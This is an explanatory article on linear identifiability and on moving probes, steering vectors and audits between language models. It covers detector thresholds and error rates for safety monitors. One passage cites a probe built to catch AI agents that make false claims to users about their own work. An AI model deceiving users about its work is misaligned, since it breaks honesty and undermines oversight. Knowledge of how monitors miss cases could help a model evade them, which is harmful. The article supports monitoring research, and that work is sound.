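# What linear identifiability guarantees for transferring probes, steering vectors and audits between models

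## Probes, steering vectors and audits, and why one would move them between models

A class of neural networks is linearly identifiable if any two models in it with the same output probabilities have internal representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, meaning a reversible mixture of rotating, stretching and skewing. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives conditions under which a large family of models, including the language models behind chatbots, has this property.

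This theoretical result bears on a practical problem in AI safety, which is how to reuse tools built for one language model on another. Companies and researchers build probes, which read a model's internal numbers to detect, say, a harmful request, and steering vectors, which change those numbers to alter what the model does. Auditors may use both when they examine a model. If a second model holds the same information in linearly transformed form, anyone who knows the transformation could in principle carry the tools over instead of building new ones. The theorem alone does not settle whether this works on real models, which rarely meet its conditions exactly.

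### Activations and output probabilities

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, the model has a vector of *d* numbers for every token position, called the activation at that layer and position, where *d* is the model's width. An activation can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. In the usual design, each layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream, and the activation is the sum so far. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used models of width 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120.

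Most safety tools read intermediate layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from the middle of Google's model, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a layer a little under halfway up.

The final layer has a special role, because the model turns its activation directly into a prediction. For an input *x*, call this final vector the embedding, f(x). (Elsewhere "embedding" often means the vectors at the bottom of the stack.) Each token *y* in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding g(y). The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's raw score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

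p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

In a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, suppose the embedding is (2, 1) and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "car". The logits are 2, 1 and −3, and the softmax gives probabilities of about 73% for "cat", 27% for "dog" and 0.5% for "car".

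Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding leaves every dot product unchanged. The embedding becomes (4, 1) and the unembedding of "cat" becomes (0.5, 0). The two toy models therefore produce identical outputs, although their internal vectors differ. Under the theorem's conditions, the internal vectors of models with identical outputs can differ only in this linear way.

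The theorem applies only to f and g. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) considers only these "last" representations because the existing proofs cover no others. Most of the tools are applied to middle layers, so a guarantee about the final layer does not cover them.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a linear classifier that turns an activation *h* into a score, w·h + b, where *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a learned offset. With w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, the activation (3, 1) scores 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Shifting the activation in any direction perpendicular to *w* does not change the score.

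Training a probe requires labeled texts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", whose unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. He ran the prompts through each model, recorded the activations, and fitted a logistic regression to separate the two groups.

A steering vector *v* is a vector added to a model's activations while it runs, to change what it writes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), for example, adding a vector makes a model reply in another European language although the prompts never ask for it. The vector is usually a difference of means, which is the average of the activations on texts that have some concept minus the average on texts that lack it. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), then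 v = (3, 0). An early method took the difference from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of diverse pairs instead, which reduces the noise in the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) considers the common alternatives and adopts the difference of means as the simpler and well-supported choice.

The vectors *w* and *v* are different objects, though both have length *d* and people often use one in place of the other. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness, the best probing direction shifted three models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Any account of moving tools between models therefore has to treat *w* and *v* separately.

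### Detectors and their error rates

A detector is a probe plus a threshold *t*, which turns the probe's score into a decision, such as whether to block a request. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds *t*. Google has put detectors of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. As Kramár and colleagues point out, having a second language model read every conversation could double the bill, while a probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

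The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose two harmful texts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. With a threshold of t = 2.5, the detector flags one of the two harmful texts and neither harmless one, so the rates are 50% and 0%. With t = 0.5, it flags both harmful texts but also one harmless text, so the rates are 100% and 50%. The detector's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

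AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the toy case, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a detector with t = 2.5 then flags all four texts. Changing the model can shift scores in this way.

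Even without any such shift, a probe with a high AUROC can miss most of what it is meant to catch when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to catch AI agents that make false claims to users about their own work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught them all. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so these detection rates are rough.

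The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless texts are counted. At the default threshold of zero, Tsatsos's probes flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a company with many users, the rate on ordinary instructions may well matter more. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold using a formula that weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

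### Why reuse is attractive

Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes how operators also change deployed models between releases, compressing them to save money or fine-tuning them for a task, while the probe stays the same. Filters that use only the text of prompts and replies are easier to transfer between models, but they cannot detect what happens inside the model before it answers.

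*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how many labels it takes to train a new probe. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using between 32 and a million labels, and tracked the error, defined as 1 − AUROC. The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor that depends on the model's size. To get halfway from 0.5 to its floor, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels, and the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240. On the fitted curve, getting nine tenths of the way takes nine times as many labels, or roughly 74,000 and 2,200. Reusing a probe therefore saves fewer labels on larger models.

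When labels describe the text ("this request is harmful"), one can often reuse the old labelled texts by running them through the new model, but labels that describe the model's own behaviour ("this answer was unsafe") must be made again for every model, because every model gives different answers. Besides labelling, someone has to choose a layer, fit the probe and validate it, as Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They add that a portable probe would help where access to models or data is restricted, since one team could build it on a model it can access and give it to another team.

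An audit takes more work than a probe. Here, an audit means an examination of a model that supports a stated claim about its behaviour or internals with evidence and error rates. Developers already do this kind of work for each release. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5, for example, combined behavioural tests with analyses of the model's internals. Its findings concern that model, and earlier models served only as comparisons. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that outside auditors are becoming a key part of plans to control advanced AI, but that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If part of an audit's evidence carried over to the next model, auditors would have less to redo.

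### The question

The simplest way to reuse a probe would be to copy its weights into the new model. Between separately trained models this usually fails, and often it is not even possible. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and an activation of Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, so the dot product does not exist. Where the widths do agree, as they do for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the axes need not. Return to the two toy models with identical outputs, and let a probe score the first coordinate minus 3. On the first model the embedding (2, 1) scores −1. On the second the same input has the embedding (4, 1) and scores +1. With a threshold of zero, the copied probe gives the opposite verdict on the same text. (Successors trained from a common base are a partial exception, because they start out with the same axes.)

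What the copied probe lacks is a translation between the two spaces. Write h1 for the activation of a source model on some input and h2 for the activation of a target model on the same input, and suppose that

h2 = M h1 + c,

where *M* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a fixed offset. In the toy case *M* doubles the first coordinate and *c* is zero. What then carries over from model 1 to model 2, at what cost, and when does the supposition hold?

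Three claims are tangled up in the hope of reuse, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One claim is that the map exists. The theorem addresses this claim, but it requires the two models to have the same width, the same set of output tokens and equal output probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues note that separately trained models will almost never have exactly equal output probabilities, even when they learn from the same data. No invertible matrix can map between models of different widths, so the best one can hope for is a rectangular matrix that fits approximately.

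Whether the map can be estimated is a separate question from whether it exists. To estimate it, one runs the same texts through both models and fits *M* and *c* to the matched activations. This would save the work of labelling concepts, because the fit needs no concept labels. But if the source activations don't vary along some direction across the sampled texts, the data can't determine what *M* does to that direction, even if a perfect map exists.

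The claim that matters to a user is that the tool still works after the move. For a steering vector, this means that the target model's behaviour changes as intended. For a detector, it means acceptable error rates at a chosen threshold, which a good AUROC does not guarantee. How well a tool works after the move is only loosely related to how well the map fits. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit maps between three models from different families. On the texts of interest, these maps explained only 13–47% of the variation in the target's activations. The probes they moved still kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes, while steering vectors moved with the same kind of map kept 44–93% of their effect.

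## The theorem that two models with the same outputs differ by a linear map

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its output distribution determines its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Roeder and colleagues (ICML 2021) therefore ask only whether two models with the same outputs must have the same embeddings f(x) and unembeddings g(y) up to an invertible linear map.

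The theorem covers any model that feeds dot products f(x)·g(y) into a softmax. Such models include GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers with a linear last layer. Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, falls outside the theorem because it applies a further nonlinear function to the dot product.

### The statement and the proof

A model of width *d* satisfies the diversity condition if there are *d* inputs whose embeddings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and *d* pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent. The embeddings and the unembedding differences then each span the whole *d*-dimensional space.

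The theorem concerns two models of the same width *d* that give the same probability p(y | x) for every input *x* and every token *y*. If one of them satisfies the diversity condition, there is an invertible *d* × *d* matrix *M* such that f2(x) = M f1(x) for every *x*.

The proof starts with one input *x* and two tokens, *a* and *b*. Equal probabilities have equal ratios:

p2(a | x) / p2(b | x) = p1(a | x) / p1(b | x).

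Each probability is an exponential divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary. Within one model that sum is the same for *a* and *b*, so it cancels, even if the two models have different sums:

exp(f2(x)·g2(a)) / exp(f2(x)·g2(b)) = exp(f1(x)·g1(a)) / exp(f1(x)·g1(b)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

(g2(a) − g2(b))·f2(x) = (g1(a) − g1(b))·f1(x).

One such equation fixes f2(x) along a single direction, so it takes *d* of them to fix the whole vector. Suppose that model 2 is the one that satisfies the diversity condition (the argument works equally well the other way round). Choose *d* token pairs whose differences are independent in model 2, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L2. Make the differences of the same pairs in model 1 the columns of L1. The *d* equations then become

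L2ᵀ f2(x) = L1ᵀ f1(x),

and because L2 is invertible,

f2(x) = M f1(x), with M = (L1 L2⁻¹)ᵀ.

Since L1 and L2 contain only unembeddings, *M* is the same for every input. To show that *M* is invertible, take *d* inputs whose embeddings in model 2 are linearly independent. Let F2 be the matrix with those embeddings as columns, and F1 the matrix with model 1's embeddings of the same inputs. Then F2 = M F1. Since F2 has full rank, and a product of square matrices has full rank only if both factors do, *M* is invertible.

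The original paper drops the transpose in *M* after its eighth equation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) prints the map correctly. The original also assumes that both L1 and L2 are invertible. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) showed that diversity in one model is enough. The other model then satisfies the condition too, because an invertible map preserves linear independence.

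Unembeddings follow a different rule. Substituting M f1(x) for f2(x) in the logarithmic equation shows that Mᵀ(g2(a) − g2(b)) and g1(a) − g1(b) have the same dot product with every embedding of model 1. Those embeddings span the space, so the two vectors must be equal, which means that

g2(a) − g2(b) = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ (g1(a) − g1(b)).

The unembedding differences therefore transform by the inverse transpose of *M*. The earlier toy case, in which one coordinate doubled in the embeddings and halved in the unembeddings, is an example.

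This rule applies only to differences between unembeddings. Adding one fixed vector *k* to every unembedding changes all the logits at an input by the same amount, f(x)·k, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The outputs therefore don't determine the absolute position of the unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average unembedding from each one.

Adding a fixed vector to every embedding f(x), however, changes the probabilities, because it shifts different tokens' logits by different amounts. The theorem therefore has no offset *c*. An offset does appear when a model also adds a learned bias to each token's logit. One can fold the bias into the dot product by appending a 1 to every embedding and the token's bias to its unembedding. If the lengthened vectors satisfy the diversity condition, the theorem applies to them. The map must send the appended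 1 to a 1, so on the original vectors it takes the form h2 = M h1 + c.

### A case with two dimensions and three tokens

Model 1 is the toy model from the previous section, and it embeds an input as (2, 1). Model 2 has different unembeddings and embeds the same input as (3, 1).

| Token | Unembedding in model 1 | Logit in model 1 | Unembedding in model 2 | Logit in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
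| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| car | (−1, −1) | −3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Every logit is 3 higher in model 2, so both models give the same probabilities. Suppose they also agree on all other inputs.

We can find *M* by pairing "cat" with "car" and "dog" with "car". The differences are (2, 1) and (1, 2) in model 1, and (2, −1) and (1, 1) in model 2. These are the columns of L1 and L2. The product L1 L2⁻¹ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and *M* is its transpose, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). *M* maps (2, 1) to (3, 1), as required. Without the transpose, the result would be (2, 3), and model 2 would give "dog" a probability of about 98%.

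When the premises hold exactly, one can compute *M* from the two models' unembedding tables alone, without running any text through either model.

The example also shows why the rule for unembeddings must be stated for the differences between them. Model 1's three unembeddings add up to (0, 0), so any matrix would map them to vectors that also add up to zero. Model 2's add up to (3, 0), so no matrix maps Model 1's unembeddings to Model 2's. Roeder and colleagues claim in an appendix that a linear map relates the unembeddings themselves, which is too strong.

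Angles and lengths also differ between the models. The directions "cat minus car" and "dog minus car" are about 37° apart in model 1 and about 72° apart in model 2, although the models give identical outputs. A cosine similarity measured in one model therefore need not hold in another, even when both models meet all of the theorem's conditions.

### What each premise requires

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the two models' probabilities are exactly equal. Marconato and colleagues describe an idealised case where this holds. If both models are flexible enough to represent the data's true distribution, and both reach the best possible score on the same data, they must both have learned that distribution, so their probabilities are equal.

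They also give reasons why real models fall short of this. A model of width *d* can produce only a limited range of distributions, because a table of its log-ratios for all inputs and tokens has rank at most *d*. Language may need a higher rank, perhaps higher than any finite width provides. If two models cannot match the data, their outputs may differ from it in different ways. A softmax also never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so no model of this form can exactly match real text, in which some sequences of tokens never occur. Models whose outputs are close but not equal need a separate analysis.

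The diversity condition is easier to meet. With *K* possible outputs there are at most *K* − 1 independent differences between unembeddings, so a model of width *d* needs at least *d* + 1 outputs. Language models easily meet this minimum, with tens of thousands of tokens and a width of a few thousand. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised unembeddings give dependent differences with probability zero. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes the condition as the last linear layer being in some sense "full rank", and treats it as a condition on the model more than on the data. Full rank is a weak property, though, because a matrix can have it and still barely vary along some direction. A tiny difference in outputs can then go with a large difference in embeddings.

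Classifiers with few classes cannot meet the condition. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so if the final layer has 512 dimensions, the outputs leave at least 503 of them unconstrained. If a safety filter's only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", they constrain a single direction.

The models need a shared vocabulary as well as equal width, since the proof compares the probabilities of the same token in both. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the tokens shared by models with different vocabularies.

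The theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires the models to agree only on inputs that have positive probability under the data distribution, and its conclusion covers only those inputs. If *M* relates the unembedding differences of two diverse models, then f2(x) = M f1(x) holds at an input exactly when the models give the same probabilities there.

### Effective subspaces

Marconato and colleagues assume neither diversity nor equal width. Their result uses the fact that some parts of an embedding may not affect the output.

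A model's embeddings span a space *F*, and the differences between its unembeddings span a space *G*. The output probabilities depend only on dot products between vectors in *F* and vectors in *G*, so any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to *G* has no effect on them, and neither does any part of an unembedding difference that is perpendicular to *F*. The effective subspace of the embeddings is the projection of *G* onto *F*, and that of the unembeddings is the projection of *F* onto *G*. The two subspaces have the same dimension, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity.

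In one of the paper's examples, the embeddings of a three-dimensional model vary along axes 1 and 2, and the unembedding differences vary along axes 1 and 3. Only axis 1 contributes to the dot products, so both effective subspaces are that axis and the effective complexity is 1. (The projector onto *G* printed there contains axis 2 where it should have axis 1.)

By their Theorem 5, two models of any widths give the same probabilities if and only if their effective subspaces have the same dimension, and invertible linear maps connect the effective parts of their embeddings and of their unembedding differences in a way that preserves the dot products. When the widths are equal and one model satisfies the diversity condition, the effective subspaces fill the whole space and the theorem reduces to the original one.

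All models with the same outputs have the same effective complexity, so it is a property of the output distribution rather than of a particular network. A model of width 4,096 can therefore match a model of width 2,048 exactly only if at least 2,048 of the larger model's dimensions have no effect on its output. Two models of different widths that both satisfy the diversity condition cannot have identical outputs.

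Outside the effective subspace, the embeddings can differ in any way. Marconato and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional model whose three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because these share a first coordinate, the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same number to every logit and cancels in the softmax. Their second model has the same unembeddings, but a rapidly oscillating cosine wave is added to the first coordinate of its embeddings. The two models have the same outputs, but no linear map connects their embeddings. A probe that used the first coordinate of the original model could fail completely on the altered one, and comparing the outputs would not reveal the failure.

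### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns inside language models, including directions that separate English text from other text. Marconato and colleagues ask whether a pattern found in one model must also exist in every other model with the same outputs.

Their main definition concerns a passage *s* followed by a question *q*, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model has one embedding for the passage alone, f(s), and another for the passage with the question appended, f(s + q). It represents the question linearly if there are a matrix *A* and a vector *a*, the same for all passages, such that

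P f(s + q) = P (A f(s) + a) for every passage *s*.

Here *P* projects onto a chosen subspace that contains the differences between the possible answers' unembeddings, in this case g(yes) − g(no). So the part of the later embedding that determines the choice between "yes" and "no" is a linear function of the earlier embedding, plus a constant.

After the question, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are (g(yes) − g(no))·f(s + q). By the definition, this equals w·f(s) + b, with w = Aᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b = a·(g(yes) − g(no)). A linear probe on the passage alone therefore gives the answer the model would give if asked the question.

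Theorem 14 shows that if two models have the same output probabilities and one represents a question linearly, the other does too, provided that the relevant directions lie in the effective subspaces. For a yes-or-no question, g(yes) − g(no) must lie in the effective subspace of the unembeddings and *w* in the effective subspace of the embeddings. When these conditions hold, either all models with that output distribution have the linear property and the linear probe that comes with it, or none do.

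For models of equal width that satisfy the diversity condition, the proviso always holds, because f1(x) = M⁻¹ f2(x) and so any linear function of model 1's embeddings is also a linear function of model 2's. This includes every linear probe on the final layer, even one trained on human labels that the model itself would get wrong. The theorem guarantees that a matching probe exists in model 2, but its weights will generally differ from those of the probe in model 1.

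If *w* lies partly outside the effective subspace, the guarantee fails. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this by squaring the components that have no effect on the output. Suppose one such component is +1 for English passages and −1 for all others. After squaring, it is 1 for every passage, so a probe on that component can no longer distinguish English passages from the others, even though both models still give the same outputs.

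The paper treats steering similarly. A vector *v* steers only one question if adding it to f(s) changes the linear prediction of the answer to that question and no other. For yes-or-no questions, *v* must be perpendicular to the probe directions of all the other questions but not to that of the steered question. Such a vector exists whenever the steered question's probe direction is not a weighted sum of the others. Adding *v* could then, for example, change the answer about English without changing the answer about whether the text contains a plus sign.

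This result is limited because it concerns only the formula A f(s) + a. A transformer computes f(s + q), the embedding after the question, from its earlier layers and not from f(s). Adding a vector to the final-layer f(s) therefore changes the next-token prediction at that position but does not change f(s + q).

Theorem 15 deals with parallel differences between unembeddings, such as "easiest" minus "easy" and "luckiest" minus "lucky". Two differences are parallel within the effective subspace exactly when the log-ratios of the two token pairs are proportional across all contexts. For instance, when the odds of "easiest" against "easy" double, the odds of "luckiest" against "lucky" might double too. This condition depends only on the outputs, so if it holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same outputs. Outside the effective subspace, directions that are parallel in one model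 need not be parallel in another.

Marconato and colleagues point out that equal outputs alone do not explain why researchers often see parallel directions when they plot embeddings or unembeddings along the few directions of greatest variation. Models with equal outputs can still differ by large distortions outside the effective subspaces, which would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Either the models in use happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or something in the architecture or the training keeps the distortions small. The theorem may therefore be only part of the reason when two real models turn out to be linearly related.

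### Why the proof stops at the final layer

The proof depends on the embedding entering the output through a dot product, but activations from a middle layer reach the output only through the nonlinear layers above. Suppose model 1 computes a number *h* in a middle layer, while model 2 computes *h*³ there and takes the cube root in a later layer. The two models can have identical outputs, yet no linear map turns *h* into *h*³. Real layers may be unable to do this exactly, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Roeder and colleagues therefore describe the earlier layers of GPT-2 as not necessarily identifiable.

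The theorem would apply to the tools at the final layer, but steering there would achieve little. Adding *v* to f(x) changes the logit of each token *y* by v·g(y), which is the same for every input. Final-layer steering therefore only makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Changing how a model processes a request requires intervening at an earlier layer.

Linear maps may still exist at the intermediate layers, where most probes and steering vectors are used. Marconato and colleagues cite experiments that found their kind of linearity between a passage and a question in hidden layers too. But researchers have to measure whether a given middle layer of one model maps linearly onto a layer of another.

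## How a probe and a steering vector change under a known linear map

Suppose we know the exact map between two models, so that h2 = M h1 + c for every activation, and *M* is invertible. We can then use algebra to move probes and steering vectors from model 1 to model 2, but the two follow different rules. Both are lists of *d* numbers, so a program can multiply either one by *M* without raising an error. For a probe, this is usually the wrong operation and can ruin it even though the map is exact.

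### The two rules

A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. Steering model 1 replaces h1 with h1 + v1, and the corresponding activation in model 2 is

M(h1 + v1) + c = (M h1 + c) + M v1 = h2 + M v1.

The equivalent steering vector in model 2 is therefore v2 = M v1. The offset *c* cancels because it shifts the start and end of the displacement equally. For the same reason, computing a difference of means in model 2 from the same texts gives exactly M v1.

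A probe is a function that turns an activation into a score. To keep the score the same, solve the map for h1 and substitute the result into the probe's formula:

w1·h1 + b1 = w1·M⁻¹(h2 − c) + b1 = (M⁻ᵀ w1)·h2 + b1 − (M⁻ᵀ w1)·c,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *M*. The new weights are w2 = M⁻ᵀ w1 and the new bias is b2 = b1 − w2·c. If someone moves the weights but forgets the bias, every score shifts by w2·c and the threshold is in the wrong place.

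*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives both rules. The unembedding differences in the theorem follow the probe rule because each is a probe on the final layer.

Together the rules preserve the dot product of a probe and a steering vector:

w2·v2 = (M⁻ᵀ w1)·(M v1) = w1·(M⁻¹ M v1) = w1·v1.

Adding *v* to an activation raises the probe's score by w·v. Adding the moved vector therefore raises the moved probe's score by the same amount.

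### A worked example

Let *M* have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), let *c* and the bias be zero, and let the probe and the steering vector in model 1 both be (1, 0). In model 2, the rules give the probe w2 = (0.5, −0.5) and the steering vector v2 = (2, 0). Applying *M* to the probe would wrongly give (2, 0).

| Activation in model 1 | Activation in model 2 | Correct score | Score of the wrongly moved probe |
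|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 1 | 0 |

The wrong rule ranks the three activations in reverse order, so changing the threshold cannot fix the probe. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the same mistake removed most of a probe's performance whenever the target model was Gemma.

The opposite mistake is to transfer the steering vector with the probe rule, which gives (0.5, −0.5). Mapped back into model 1, this vector is also (0.5, −0.5), but the intended one was (1, 0). The model gets half the intended change along the first axis and an unintended change along the second.

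The cosine between the probe and the steering vector is 1 in model 1. In model 2 it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, although both tools work exactly as before. Researchers often use such cosines to judge whether a probe and a steering vector represent "the same direction", but the answer can depend on which of two equivalent models they examine.

### Using a probe's weights for steering

A common shortcut is to train a probe and add its weights to the activations. In the example, this means adding (1, 0) in model 1 and (0.5, −0.5) in model 2, which are not equivalent interventions. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no fixed rule for turning probe weights alone into steering vectors gives matching results under every invertible map, except the rule that always returns zero.

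Even a change of scale affects probes and steering vectors differently. If every activation in model 2 is ten times as long as in model 1, the equivalent steering vector is ten times as long, but the equivalent probe is a tenth as long. Adding that probe's weights to model 2's activations would therefore give a push a hundred times too weak. Real models do differ in scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

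The covariance of the activations can supply the further information needed to convert soundly between a probe and a steering vector. If Σ1 is the covariance matrix in model 1, the one in model 2 is Σ2 = M Σ1 Mᵀ, so Σ2 w2 = M Σ1 w1. The product of the covariance and a probe therefore changes under M as a steering vector does. The Fisher discriminant is the probe that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each class. Sadeghi and Becker show that its product with the covariance points along the difference of means, the usual steering vector.

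For the final layer, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes "dual steering" instead of adding a probe to an embedding, which it calls a "type mismatch". Dual steering averages the unembeddings, weighted by the model's current token probabilities, and adds a multiple of the probe's weights to this average. It then finds the embedding whose predictions produce the new average. The paper proves that, among all embeddings with a chosen probe score, dual steering gives the one that changes the output distribution least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one. Two equivalent models agree on the probe scores and the output distributions, so dual steering has the same result in both. In a test on Gemma-3-4B that aimed to turn a verb into its third-person form, dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to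 "maintains", while adding the probe directly also raised the probability of unrelated tokens such as "to".

Some interventions use one vector in both roles. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues (2024) of how models refuse requests. One experiment in that study adds a difference of means to the activations, and another removes that direction from them. Removing a direction involves measuring how much of it an activation contains, as a probe does, and then subtracting that amount. In the worked example, removing (1, 0) from an activation (a, b) in model 1 leaves (0, b), which corresponds to (b, b) in model 2. Mapping the vector with *M* and removing it in the ordinary way in model 2 leaves (0, b) instead. Measuring with w2 and subtracting along v2 gives the correct result, (b, b).

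### When the two rules coincide

If *M* is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or a reflection, then MᵀM is the identity matrix and M⁻ᵀ = M, so both rules give the same vector. Sadeghi and Becker used an orthogonal map as a control for this reason. If *M* also stretches all directions by a common factor *s*, the two rules give vectors with the same direction but different lengths, because the map multiplies the steering vector's length by *s* and divides the probe's by *s*.

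One can reduce any invertible map to an orthogonal one by first whitening both models, which means rescaling the activations of each so that they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations. With Σ2 = M Σ1 Mᵀ, the map between the whitened activations is

R = Σ2^(−1/2) M Σ1^(1/2),

and multiplying out R Rᵀ gives the identity. Cosines between whitened directions are then the same in both models. The drawback is that whitening enlarges directions in which the activations barely vary, where noise may dominate. Yao and colleagues also report an objection from other researchers, who argue that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. A right angle between two concepts in whitened space is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as independent.

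### What stays the same and what does not

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the kinds of map that leave them unchanged. The table below lists some of these measurements and adds the tools discussed here. Each row also includes everything in the rows above it, and an offset *c* is allowed in every row.

| If *M* is | What matches in the two models |
|---|---|
| any invertible matrix | whether some linear probe separates two sets of activations; every score and decision of a moved probe, and so its AUROC; the difference of means, moved as a vector; the Fisher discriminant, moved as a probe; the number of dimensions the activations span |
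| a rotation with uniform stretching | angles and cosines between directions; principal components; which activations are nearest neighbours; the maximum-margin probe |
| a rotation | lengths and distances; the numerical strength of a steering vector; ridge-regularised probes |

A general invertible map changes both angles and principal components, the directions of greatest variation. For example, stretching a direction with little variation a hundredfold can make it the first principal component.

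Such maps also occur inside single models. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the dot products of queries and keys determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves those dot products unchanged, as with steering vectors and probes. The usual method of encoding word positions restricts the choice of matrix but still allows some distortion of angles. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens.

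The probes in the table differ because people fit them differently. The Fisher discriminant is Σw⁻¹Δμ, where Σw is the average covariance within the two classes and Δμ is the difference of their means. In model 2 it becomes (M Σw Mᵀ)⁻¹ M Δμ = M⁻ᵀ Σw⁻¹ Δμ, so refitting the probe in model 2 gives the same result as moving it there. But Σw has no inverse when there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions, which is usually the case. Tsatsos, for example, had far fewer prompts than dimensions.

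With so few texts, many probes separate the classes perfectly, and the fitting method determines which one results. Ridge regularisation favours small weights. A maximum-margin probe puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and logistic regression on separable data approaches this probe as the penalty on the weights vanishes. Both criteria depend on lengths, which *M* changes.

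Suppose the training data in the worked example are one positive text at (1, 0) and one negative text at (−1, 0). The maximum-margin probe in model 1 is (1, 0). In model 2 the texts lie at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The maximum-margin probe retrained on them is (0.5, 0), whereas the probe moved from model 1 is (0.5, −0.5). Both give the training texts scores of 1 and −1. But for a new text at (−0.2, 1) in model 1, which lies at (0.6, 1) in model 2, the moved probe gives −0.2, like the original, and the retrained probe gives +0.3. Moving a probe and retraining it on the same texts can therefore lead to different decisions, even when the map is exact.

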